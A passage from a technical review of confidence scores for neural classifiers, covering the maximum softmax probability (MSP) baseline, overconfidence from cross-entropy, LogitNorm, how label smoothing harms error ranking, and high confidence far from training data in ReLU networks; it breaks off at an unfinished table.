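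The result also depended on the strength of the noise, which had a standard deviation of 1. The notebook's code includes a comment that detection fails if the standard deviation is raised to 100, but that this case is unrealistic.

Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are "not directly useful as confidence estimates", but that they tend to be lower for errors and OOD inputs than for correct predictions, and that this difference is often enough for detection. Their evidence supports both claims, though the success of detection depends more on the task and the network than the word "often" suggests.

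### What the experiments could not show

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported one network per task. They used a statistical test to confirm that every AUROC differed from chance, but the result holds only for the network tested. Comparing the two versions of the paper gives some idea of how much the network matters, because the CIFAR classifiers changed. The first version used narrower networks and trained them for 31 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 50.

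| Task | AUROC, first version | AUROC, published version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 errors | 93 | 93 |
| CIFAR-100 errors | 86 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 against SUN | 94 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10 against Gaussian noise | 84 | 97 |
| CIFAR-100 against SUN | 80 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100 against Gaussian noise | 84 | 88 |

Error detection barely changed, while some OOD results moved by more than ten points. The mean MSP on noise for CIFAR-10 fell from 98% to 77%. Two pairs of networks are too few to establish a rule, but a single OOD result clearly depends as much on the network as on the score.

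*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) kept MSP as the score and found that pre-training the network on other data improved OOD detection. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that many older text models, including bag-of-words and recurrent networks, were often worse than chance at detecting OOD text, while pretrained Transformers did better. So the high AUROCs that Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained with simple models on Reuters stories did not generalize to other text.

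The images were also small, and the datasets had at most 100 classes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) compared scores on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of objects, and Places365, a dataset of scenes. The maximum logit beat MSP on all three metrics for both datasets, an advantage that had been hard to see in earlier small-scale tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel did not test the maximum logit or the margin. The one alternative they tried, the divergence of the softmax probabilities from a uniform distribution, ranks inputs in the same order as entropy, and its results closely tracked those of MSP. The first version of their paper mentions an exception that the published version omits. On CIFAR-100 against Gaussian noise, the divergence reached an AUROC of 93%, while MSP reached only 84%.

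Many of the OOD sets were easy to separate from the training data. Noise looks nothing like a photograph, and scenes differ from CIFAR's objects in more than their class. The Omniglot test left out alphabets whose characters look like digits, according to a comment in the notebook. This sensibly avoided ambiguous labels, but it also removed the hardest cases. Current benchmarks use OOD images much closer to the training classes.

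A detector with a high AUROC can also accept many out-of-distribution inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which builds on the baseline by rescaling the logits and slightly altering the input. The sample output on ODIN's code page, *odin pytorch*, includes the MSP baseline for a CIFAR-10 network tested on crops of Tiny-ImageNet images. MSP had an AUROC of 95.3%, about the same as Hendrycks and Gimpel's result on SUN, but its FPR95 was 34.8%, so more than a third of the unfamiliar images would have been accepted.

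### A method that beat the baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a more elaborate detector, called an abnormality module. They first trained a classifier together with a decoder, a second set of layers trained to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal features. They then froze both and trained more layers to tell clean training examples from artificially distorted ones. Among other signals, the module used the squared differences between the input and its reconstruction, which should be larger when the input is unlike the training data.

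On speech, the module raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%, although the test distortions differed from those used to train it. On MNIST, it raised the average from 93% to nearly 100%. According to the paper's introduction, the module did not outperform the baseline on every task, but it did better or nearly tied in every comparison in the published tables.

The speech results also show why MSP performed poorly. The test mixed speech with recorded background noise, which raised this classifier's error rate only slightly, from 29.7% on the clean test set to 30.4%. MSP's AUROC for car noise was 70%. The recurrent network from the main experiments made more than twice as many transcription errors when noise was added, and there MSP detected car noise with an AUROC of 98%. MSP therefore detected noise well only when the noise made the network much less accurate. This is reasonable for error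 detection, but detecting a faulty microphone requires something like the module.

The module's drawback is that it needs abnormal examples for training. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* later developed a related approach, which trains the network on a separate dataset of outliers that does not overlap with the test data.

### How researchers use the baseline now

Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended that other researchers choose a variety of datasets and networks and compare any new method with MSP computed from the same classifier, rather than treat the published numbers as a target. They also asked researchers to report the classifier's accuracy, because a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect AUPR for errors.

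Researchers still use MSP as a baseline. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) tested OOD detection on images of plant diseases and compared every other method with the MSP of an ordinary fine-tuned network. *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP* (2026) applied a newer score to text classifiers with 176 classes and found no clear advantage over MSP or the maximum logit.

MSP also serves as a check on whether a new score adds any information. *TriScore* (2026) proposes a score based on how easily small changes to an input alter the prediction. On clean data, this score detected errors about as well as MSP, but the part of it that MSP could not predict detected them at close to chance level. Under adversarial attack, where someone alters inputs to mislead the network, that part helped detect OOD inputs, with AUROCs of 55% to 70%.

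Maximum softmax probability (MSP) remains a strong baseline for detecting errors on familiar inputs. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured an average AUROC of 87.6% for MSP and 87.4% for the margin across 16 combinations of image network and dataset. A score based on whether predictions stayed the same under mild distortions reached 81.9% and took 8 to 15 times as much computation. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), combining MSP and entropy with a measure of distance from the training data made error detection worse. The classifier in that study had a mean MSP of 98.1% but an accuracy of 92.4% on a sample of 1,000 images, so its probabilities were too high even though they ranked its predictions well.

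## How training with cross-entropy enlarges margins

A classifier can rank its predictions well and still give most of them too high a probability, as the *ShiftGuard* classifier did. Much of this overconfidence comes from the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a network widens its margins, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. The wider margins can spoil the ranking if they grow by different factors on different inputs.

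### Why the training loss keeps falling

With two classes, the softmax gives the true class a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−m), where m is the training margin. The cross-entropy loss is therefore ln(1 + e^−m). The table shows this loss at several margins, along with its slope, the rate at which the loss falls as the margin grows.

| Training margin | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.00005 | 0.99995 |
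| −5 | 5.0067 | 0.9933 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The slope of the loss has magnitude 1 / (1 + e^m), which shrinks quickly once the margin m is positive but never reaches zero. A margin of 5 already gives the true class a probability of 99.3%, but the loss is lower at a margin of 10 and lower still at 20.

The same thing happens with more classes. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the softmax probability of that class, minus 1 if it is the true class. The photograph of a cat has logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, which give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If gradient descent could act on the logits directly, a step of size 1 would raise the cat logit by 1 − 0.844 = 0.156 and lower the other two by 0.114 and 0.042. The margin would grow from 2 to 2.27, even though the prediction was already right.

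Training changes the network's weights, which moves the logits of many inputs at once. Doubling the weights and constants of the last layer doubles every logit and every margin without changing any predicted class. If the network classifies all its training examples correctly, this doubling always lowers the training loss, so no finite set of weights minimises it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that, for linear classifiers that can fit every training example, gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit while their direction approaches the one with the widest gap between classes.

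A single training example that stays misclassified is enough to stop this growth. Its loss rises roughly in proportion to the scale of the logits, while the losses on the other examples cannot fall below zero, so further scaling eventually raises the total loss. However, large networks can usually fit their whole training set.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network that minimised cross-entropy on unlimited data would be perfectly calibrated. The bias towards overconfidence comes from finite data rather than from the loss itself. A photograph that half of all people would call a cat and half a dog typically appears in the training set once, with one label. A network that can memorise that label lowers its loss by assigning it a probability close to 1.

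### Test loss can rise while test error falls

Enlarging margins raises the loss on new inputs that the model misclassifies. A held-out error with a margin of −5 has a loss of about 5, and doubling the logits raises it to about 10. The same doubling lowers the loss of a correct prediction with a margin of 5 by only 0.0067, so it takes about 750 such predictions to offset the increase from one error.

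Suppose a two-class network is right on 90% of held-out inputs, and all its margins have the same size. The average loss is lowest, at 0.33, when that size is 2.2, which gives each prediction a softmax probability of 90%. At a size of 5, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.1 × 5.0067, or about 0.51, and at 10 it is about 1.0. Increasing the margins from 5 to 10 therefore roughly doubles the test loss without changing the accuracy.

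Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this kind of overfitting in a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100. Test error and test loss both dropped sharply at epoch 250, when the learning rate was cut to a tenth. The test loss then rose while the test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Their plot rescales the loss, so it shows that the loss rose but not by how much. Stopping training at the lowest test loss would have given better probabilities but a less accurate classifier.

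Guo and colleagues compared this generation of networks with LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s. LeNet's average confidence on CIFAR-100 closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer residual network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. ECE grew as they made residual networks deeper or wider, and was also higher with batch normalisation, which standardises the signals inside a network during training. In line with the arithmetic above, Guo and colleagues suggest that a larger network can fit its training set more easily, and can then reduce its loss further only by becoming more confident, though they do not claim to have shown causation.

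These findings concern probabilities. The test loss would rise if the network had simply multiplied all its logits by a constant, and the ranking of inputs by margin would not change.

### Whether newer networks are still overconfident

The 2017 results suggested that networks would become worse calibrated as they became more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Three recent families were both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet compared with earlier networks. Two of them, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, do not use convolutions, the sliding filters that most older image networks depend on. The third, BiT, is a residual network that its developers first trained on a large collection of other images.

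The amount of pretraining data does not seem to explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. For one of the smaller networks, ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Longer pretraining made BiT more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, as one would expect if confidence keeps growing during training. Within most model families, larger networks also had a somewhat higher ECE on ordinary ImageNet images. The researchers speculate that architecture matters most.

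Newer designs do not guarantee accurate probabilities, however. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained a ConvMixer, a convolutional design inspired by the newer families, from scratch on CIFAR-100. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.4%, compared with 15.7% for a 110-layer residual network on the same data. The *ShiftGuard* classifier, from 2026, averaged a confidence almost six points above its accuracy. Overconfidence is therefore common but not universal, and depends on the training procedure and data as well as the architecture.

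Minderer and colleagues measured calibration, so their results leave open whether the newer networks also rank their predictions better.

### Common growth and uneven growth

Suppose a network makes two correct predictions with margins of 6 and 3, and a wrong one with a margin of 2. If further training doubles every logit, the margins become 12, 6 and 4. The wrong prediction still has the smallest margin, so doubling the threshold rejects the same predictions as before. With more than two classes, this rescaling can slightly change how predictions rank by MSP, but it cannot change how they rank by logit margin.

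Suppose instead that the margins grow to 12, 4 and 5. The wrong prediction now has a larger margin than one of the right ones. Dividing all the logits by a constant can't fix this, because the margins grew by different factors.

Zhu and colleagues tracked a residual network through training on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy rose throughout, but the AUROC for error detection fell in the last phase, which they call "reliable overfitting". This suggests that margins grew unevenly. Scaling all logits by the same factor probably doesn't explain the drop, because rescaling the logits of finished networks hardly improved their AUROC, even with a temperature chosen on the test set.

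Another possible explanation is that as a classifier improves, it first stops making the errors that were easiest to detect. The remaining errors could then be harder to separate from right answers, and AUROC would fall even if no individual score had become worse. The published curves do not distinguish between these causes, and both probably contribute.

Stopping early gave a higher AUROC but much lower accuracy, so it is a poor choice for most users. Zhu and colleagues had more success with methods that favour "flat minima", meaning weights that can change a little without much effect on the training loss. One such method, stochastic weight averaging, averages the network's weights over several points late in training. Another, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly.

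Combining the two raised the residual network's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 90.8% to 93.8%, lowered its ECE from 4.1% to 0.5%, and lowered its AURC from 0.0099 to 0.0056. AUROC also declined much less late in training. A method can therefore improve both the probabilities and the ranking, though the methods below often do not.

### Separating the size of the logits from their direction

In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) treated an input's logits as a vector with a length and a direction. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared logits. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, it is √21, or 4.58, and dividing by it gives a direction of 0.87, 0.44 and 0.22. The predicted class depends only on the direction, but increasing the length raises MSP. Doubling the length in this example gives logits of 8, 4 and 2 and raises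 MSP from 0.84 to 0.98.

As Wei and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average norm of its logits kept growing, both for CIFAR-10 images and for images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers that the network never trained on. The network was becoming more confident even about the SVHN images, which belong to none of its classes.

Their remedy, LogitNorm, removes the reward for lengthening the arrow. During training, it divides each example's logits by their norm, and by a constant τ, before applying the softmax:

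LogitNorm loss = −ln(e^(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ_k e^(z_k / (τ‖z‖)))

Here z_y is the logit of the true class and ‖z‖ is the norm of the logit vector. Doubling all the raw logits also doubles the norm, so the loss stays the same. The network can reduce its loss only by changing the direction of the logit vector, raising the true-class logit relative to the others as a fraction of the norm.

The constant τ sets the length of every training example's logit vector after the division. If τ is 1 and there are ten classes, the loss can never fall below 0.80, which makes training difficult. Wei and colleagues used 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which gives every vector a length of 25. The normalised margin can then reach about 26, where the loss is practically zero. LogitNorm at this setting does little to stop the network from fitting its training data with near certainty, but the network can no longer do so by making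 its logits larger.

Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, the LogitNorm loss depends on the overall level of the logits as well as the gaps between them. Adding 10 to each of the logits 4, 2 and 1 does not affect cross-entropy, but it raises the norm from 4.58 to 21.5 and shrinks the normalised gap between cat and dog from 0.44 to 0.09.

Wei and colleagues compared three ways of training the same kind of network on CIFAR-10. The second adds a penalty on the logit norm to the ordinary cross-entropy loss. At test time, they computed MSP from the raw logits, without dividing them by their norm. FPR95 and AUROC are percentages averaged over six OOD datasets, and the last two columns give average norms.

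| Training loss | FPR95 | AUROC | Norm on CIFAR-10 | Norm on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 49.5 | 91.6 | 12.80 | 10.91 |
| Cross-entropy with norm penalty | 57.6 | 73.3 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| LogitNorm | 15.7 | 96.9 | 1.48 | 0.49 |

The norm penalty made the logits about seven times smaller, but it shrank them for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, and OOD detection became worse. LogitNorm produced logits of a similar size on CIFAR-10 but much smaller ones on house numbers. Its logit norm was three times as large for familiar inputs as for unfamiliar ones, compared with 1.2 times under cross-entropy. The gain evidently comes from this difference rather than from small logits, although the LogitNorm loss does not directly reward the difference.

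The improvement was uneven across datasets. On SVHN, FPR95 fell from 50.3% to 8.0%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, so more than half of the unfamiliar images still passed as familiar. In the same test, FPR95 on Places365, one of the six datasets, fell only from 81.1% to 80.2%. Classification accuracy was about the same as with cross-entropy.

LogitNorm's raw probabilities are very inaccurate, with an ECE of 67.0% on CIFAR-10 compared with 3.2% for cross-entropy. The LogitNorm network was right about 95% of the time, so an ECE this large must come from underconfidence, with an average MSP of around 28%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.4% for LogitNorm and 0.7% for cross-entropy. Raw probabilities are a poor basis for choosing between the two networks, because the LogitNorm network was much better at detecting unfamiliar images.

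Success at detecting OOD inputs does not ensure success at detecting errors on familiar inputs. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that LogitNorm and other popular methods hinder error detection more than they help it. They argue that methods designed for OOD detection tend to lower the confidence of correct predictions on familiar inputs, bringing it closer to the confidence of errors.

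### Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss

Several other training methods discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing, the most common, takes a share α of the true class's target probability of 1 and spreads it evenly over all K classes, including the true one. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a margin of ln(0.91 / 0.01), or about 4.5. A wider margin increases the loss, so training no longer scales up the logits indefinitely.

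Mixup trains the network on blends of two images. A blend that is 70% cat and 30% dog has target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so the loss penalises the network for giving either class a probability near 1. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a power of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. With a power of 2, an example at p = 0.9 contributes a hundredth of its ordinary loss, so raising p further reduces the loss by much less than it would under ordinary cross-entropy.

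Mixup and focal loss improved calibration in the 2023 experiments by Zhu and colleagues. For the residual network on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced ECE from 4.1% to 3.0% and focal loss reduced it to 1.6%. Their effect on error detection was different. The table gives the AUROC (in percent) of MSP for separating right from wrong predictions on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss |
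|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 90.8 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 90.7 |
| Wide ResNet | 93.2 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 91.9 |
| DenseNet | 92.9 | 91.2 | 84.5 | 92.3 |
| ConvMixer | 92.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 91.3 |

Label smoothing did the most harm, worsening each network's result by six to nine points. For ResNet-110, it raised AURC from 0.0099 to 0.0245, although accuracy hardly changed. Focal loss did the least harm, and its effect on ResNet-110 was too small to be meaningful. Calibration methods did similar harm to a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, so the result is not limited to small images.

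The effects on CIFAR-100 were milder and, for mixup, more favourable. Label smoothing lowered AUROC by one to two points on the three networks other than ConvMixer. Mixup improved AURC, for which lower is better, on three of the four networks. On two of those three, the gain came from higher accuracy, because mixup increased the excess AURC, which is the part an ideal ranking would remove. For the Wide ResNet, the excess rose from 0.0302 to 0.0320 while total AURC fell from 0.0520 to 0.0505. On ConvMixer, the excess also fell, so mixup improved both accuracy and ranking.

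A method can improve the probabilities and still spoil the ranking, because ECE improves when average confidence falls to match accuracy, regardless of which predictions lose confidence. In the extreme case, every prediction gets the same confidence, as with the imaginary stock predictor that had an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 50%.

Zhu and colleagues also report that mixup and label smoothing increased the ECE computed on correct predictions alone, and they interpret this as underconfidence. But accuracy on correct predictions is 100% by definition, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier appears underconfident on this subset. The confidence histograms are better evidence, because they show more overlap between correct and incorrect predictions after label smoothing.

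### Why label smoothing harms the ranking

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that label smoothing worsens the ranking of predictions by confidence because networks match their targets better on some inputs than on others. A network that matched its smoothed targets perfectly would rank inputs just as well as one trained on unsmoothed labels. If the true probability of the predicted class is q, its smoothed target is (1 − α)q + α/K, which always rises with q.

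We compare one training step with and without smoothing, using the earlier photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 1. With α = 0.1, the smoothed targets are 0.933 for the true class and 0.033 for each of the others. As before, gradient descent acts on the logits with a step size of 1.

| Photograph shows | Change in the cat's lead over the dog, cross-entropy | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (prediction right) | +0.27 | +0.17 |
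| Dog (prediction wrong) | −1.73 | −1.63 |

Smoothing with α = 0.1 takes α off the growth of the lead when the prediction is right and off the correction when it is wrong, however confident the network was. A correct class therefore gains less of a lead than it would under ordinary cross-entropy training, and a wrong class keeps more of its lead.

Xia and colleagues state the general result in terms of the true probability that the prediction is wrong, P_error. Compared with cross-entropy, label smoothing adds

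α(1 − P_error) − α/K

to the derivative of the loss with respect to the largest logit. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so a larger value means a stronger downward push. The second term is the same for all of an input's logits and has no effect on the softmax. The first is larger when the prediction is more likely to be right. Take two predictions with the same MSP, one with a 95% chance of being right and the other with a 30% chance. With α = 0.1, the terms are 0.095 and 0.030, so smoothing pushes down the more reliable prediction about three times as hard. The push is also proportional to α, which fits the finding that stronger smoothing does more harm.

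This argument concerns single steps on training examples, so it doesn't prove that the imbalance will survive a full training run and appear on new inputs. Xia and colleagues looked for it in evaluation data by comparing right and wrong predictions with the same MSP. In a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy, the two groups had about the same maximum logit. With label smoothing, the wrong predictions had higher maximum logits than the right ones. The same pattern appeared, less clearly, in a Vision Transformer and in a network that labels each pixel of a street scene. These results fit the explanation well, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

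The pattern also makes the maximum logit and the energy score less reliable on such networks, because a high logit raises confidence under both. Xia and colleagues confirmed this for the energy score, which was much worse than MSP at detecting errors and deteriorated further with smoothing.

### How many errors smoothing lets through

To isolate the effect, Xia and colleagues trained each network from scratch with simple recipes and varied only α. On ImageNet, smoothing often slightly lowered the error rate when the classifier had to answer every time, but this advantage disappeared as coverage fell. When they required an error rate of at most 1% among accepted predictions, the coverage of every smoothed network was close to zero, which would make these networks useless for applications with strict safety requirements.

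Another test mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 drawings of the same classes. The drawings are covariate-shifted inputs because the networks were trained on photographs. The table shows the number of errors among the 9,088 predictions (about 10%) with the highest MSP.

| Smoothing (α) | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, drawings | Vision Transformer, photographs | Vision Transformer, drawings |
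|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 74 | 90 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 174 | 296 | 158 | 102 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 549 | 196 | 161 |
| 0.3 | 258 | 647 | 254 | 294 |

Even at α = 0.1, a common setting, the number of accepted errors nearly tripled for ResNet-50, from 168 to 470, and doubled for the Vision Transformer. Most of ResNet-50's additional errors were on drawings. Without smoothing, it accepted 1,148 drawings and misclassified 6.4% of them. At α = 0.3, it accepted 2,362 and misclassified 27.4%. We would expect this from the gradient argument, because the network fits unfamiliar-looking images less well, and smoothing fails to push down a wrong answer in those cases.

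In the street scenes, two networks, one trained with smoothing and one without, both labelled part of a pavement as road. Those pixels were among the ordinary network's less certain predictions, but the smoothed network was highly confident about them. A driving system that relied on the smoothed network's confidence would have had no warning of the error.

Smoothing also worsened AURCs in smaller experiments with text and tabular data, though less on the tabular data. Xia and colleagues suggest that a network can fit simple data more evenly, which would reduce the imbalance. The tabular classifiers also made so few errors that their risk-coverage curves are imprecise.

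Label smoothing may explain why some of the most accurate public ImageNet classifiers have confidence scores that rank their predictions surprisingly badly, as Galil and colleagues, and later Cattelan and Silva, found. Xia and colleagues checked the training code of several such families, including EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, and found label smoothing in all of them. They did not examine every network, and many recipes combine smoothing with mixup, so smoothing is one likely cause among several. Smoothing is so routine that some papers do not mention it, so anyone who downloads a classifier may have to read the training code to learn whether its confidence scores are affected.

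Cattelan and Silva's post-hoc normalisation can sometimes make retraining unnecessary. It divides a trained network's logits by a measure of their overall size and uses the largest result as the score. LogitNorm, despite its similar name, is a different method that changes the training loss. Xia and colleagues found that when label smoothing had made networks worse at ranking correct predictions above errors, post-hoc normalisation recovered most of the loss. It did so because it lowers the score of predictions whose maximum logit is high for their MSP, and in these networks such predictions are more often wrong. It made little difference to networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy, where the maximum logit adds little information about errors beyond MSP.

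## High confidence far from the training data

Training widens a network's margins on the training examples, and a trained network's margins can widen further as inputs get further from those examples. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this growth has no limit in almost every direction for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The ranking of inputs by confidence can therefore fail along with the probabilities, because an input unlike anything in the training data can get a higher score than every familiar one.

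### Why the margin grows without limit

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within a region, no ReLU switches between passing on its input and blocking it, so each logit is an affine function of the network's input, meaning a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Each region has its own weights and constants. This is also true of networks with convolutions, residual connections and pooling.

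Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it along a straight ray away from the origin. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so the input cannot leave a region and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually reach one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k is

z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

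where v_k is the row for class k in the region's weight matrix and a_k is a constant. The gap between classes k and j is

z_k − z_j = α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j).

If v_k · x is largest for a single class, the gap between that class's logit and every other logit eventually grows linearly with α. The margin therefore grows without limit as α increases, and MSP approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no region's weight matrix has two identical rows. Two classes with identical rows would have logits that differ by a constant throughout the region, so if those logits were the two highest, neither class's probability could approach 1. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant in that region. The output can be constant where every unit in some layer is inactive, and the theorem does not apply there.

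The "almost" in "almost any direction" is needed because two different rows, v_k and v_j, give the same growth rate along any direction x where (v_k − v_j) · x = 0. These directions form a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, so a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of lying on it.

For example, suppose the input is a single number x, and the two logits are 2x and x for all positive x. The margin is then x. The table shows MSP with and without a temperature of 10.

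| x | Logits | MSP | MSP at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | 0.881 | 0.550 |
| 5 | 10, 5 | 0.993 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 20, 10 | 0.99995 | 0.731 |
| 50 | 100, 50 | almost exactly 1 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 200, 100 | almost exactly 1 | 0.99995 |

If the training data lie between 0 and 2, an input of 10 gets a higher MSP than any input in that range. Dividing the logits by 10 gives inputs of 50 and 100 the MSPs that 5 and 10 had before. The inputs still rank in the same order, so no threshold can accept those between 0 and 2 and reject the distant ones.

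The logit margin fails in the same way as MSP. The maximum logit and the energy score also rise with x in this example, but the theorem does not imply that they always do. If the logits were −x and −2x, the margin and MSP would be the same as before, but the maximum logit and the energy score would fall as x grew, correctly marking distant inputs as unfamiliar.

### Which inputs and networks the theorem covers

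The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, usually 0 to 1, so an image can never be scaled up far enough for the proof to apply. To test how much scaling would be needed, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for the house numbers in SVHN.

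Most of these scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so Hein and colleagues also tested versions clipped to that range. The ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. Scaling by a factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of uniformly random pixel values above the maximum, and clipping then sets them to the maximum, so a typical image in the CIFAR-10 test would have been mostly white with scattered specks. The experiment therefore shows that networks can be highly confident on meaningless images within the pixel range, but the theorem does not imply this.

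Photographs of unknown objects often get lower confidence than photographs of familiar ones, as the tests of CEDA and ACET below show. The theorem does not imply that a typical photograph of an unknown object gets high confidence.

Time is one input that can keep growing. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, studied networks that use a brain scan and a date to predict whether a person will be cognitively normal, be mildly impaired or have Alzheimer's disease. They trained the networks on data from 2005 to 2008 and tested long-term predictions on data from 2016 to 2025. If the scan stays fixed and only time increases, the input moves along a ray that need not start at the origin, but the argument about convex regions still applies. The class whose logit rises fastest with time eventually gets nearly all the probability, though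 the theorem does not determine how many years this takes.

How high confidence can go also depends on the type of network. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales the signals from each input to a standard size, keeps the logits bounded. MSP therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to 1, although a margin of 10 between two classes already gives 0.99995. Batch normalisation sets no such limit because it uses statistics from the training data, so a distant input can still produce huge signals.

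Many newer networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as the GELU, which is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured one GELU network and found that its output diverged on both sides of its training data, although the GELU's shape might suggest that it would level off on one side. They caution that the theorem for ReLU networks does not automatically extend to smooth functions, and one network cannot settle whether it does.

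### Training for low confidence on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two training methods for images. One of them, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise and penalises confident predictions on it. The penalty is the logarithm of the largest class probability, which is lowest when all classes are equally probable. Half of the noise images have random pixel values and the other half are training images with their pixels shuffled. Hein and colleagues blurred both kinds and then stretched their contrast, so that the noise contained some larger patches.

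Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) applies the same penalty to harder noise images. It searches for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel that make the network as confident as possible about each image, then trains the network to be uncertain about the result. The modified images still look like noise to a person.

The table gives results, in percent, for networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Modified noise" comes from a longer search than the one used in training. AUROC measures how well MSP separates each set from CIFAR-10 test images.

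| Test images | Plain, mean MSP | Plain, AUROC | CEDA, mean MSP | CEDA, AUROC | ACET, mean MSP | ACET, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | – | 94.6 | – | 94.8 | – |
| SVHN | 80.0 | 85.0 | 32.7 | 97.8 | 26.3 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 85.0 | 76.4 | 85.2 |
| LSUN classrooms | 73.8 | 87.2 | 73.5 | 86.4 | 74.5 | 85.8 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 82.7 | 10.0 | 100 | 10.0 | 100 |
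| Modified noise | 100 | 3.5 | 98.5 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 99.9 |

The plain network's AUROC on modified noise was 3.5%, far worse than chance, because its MSP was almost always higher for this noise than for real photographs. CEDA lowered confidence on ordinary noise to 10%, the minimum with ten classes, but failed on noise modified by the search, while ACET still worked. Neither method noticeably changed the classification error, which was between 8.4% and 8.9% for all three networks.

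Both methods helped greatly with house numbers but not with CIFAR-100 images or classrooms. Under each method, a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images would also accept about 71% of CIFAR-100 images. Training a network to have low confidence on noise therefore does not lower its confidence on every unfamiliar object. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce on images whose structure resembles the training data.

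ACET also lowered the network's confidence on altered versions of real photographs. The search could still raise confidence on CIFAR-10 test images to 63% on average, compared with 100% for the plain network. ACET raised AUROC from 3% to 51%, which is only about chance level.

The theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET, because ACET leaves the architecture unchanged. In the scaling test, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and reached 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network did much better when the scaled images were clipped to the pixel range, with none of them receiving a confidence above 95%. On SVHN, half of the clipped images still received a confidence above 95%.

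### What each remedy guarantees

The remedies differ in what their designers have proved about distant inputs. K is again the number of classes.

| Remedy | Proven behaviour far from the data |
|---|---|
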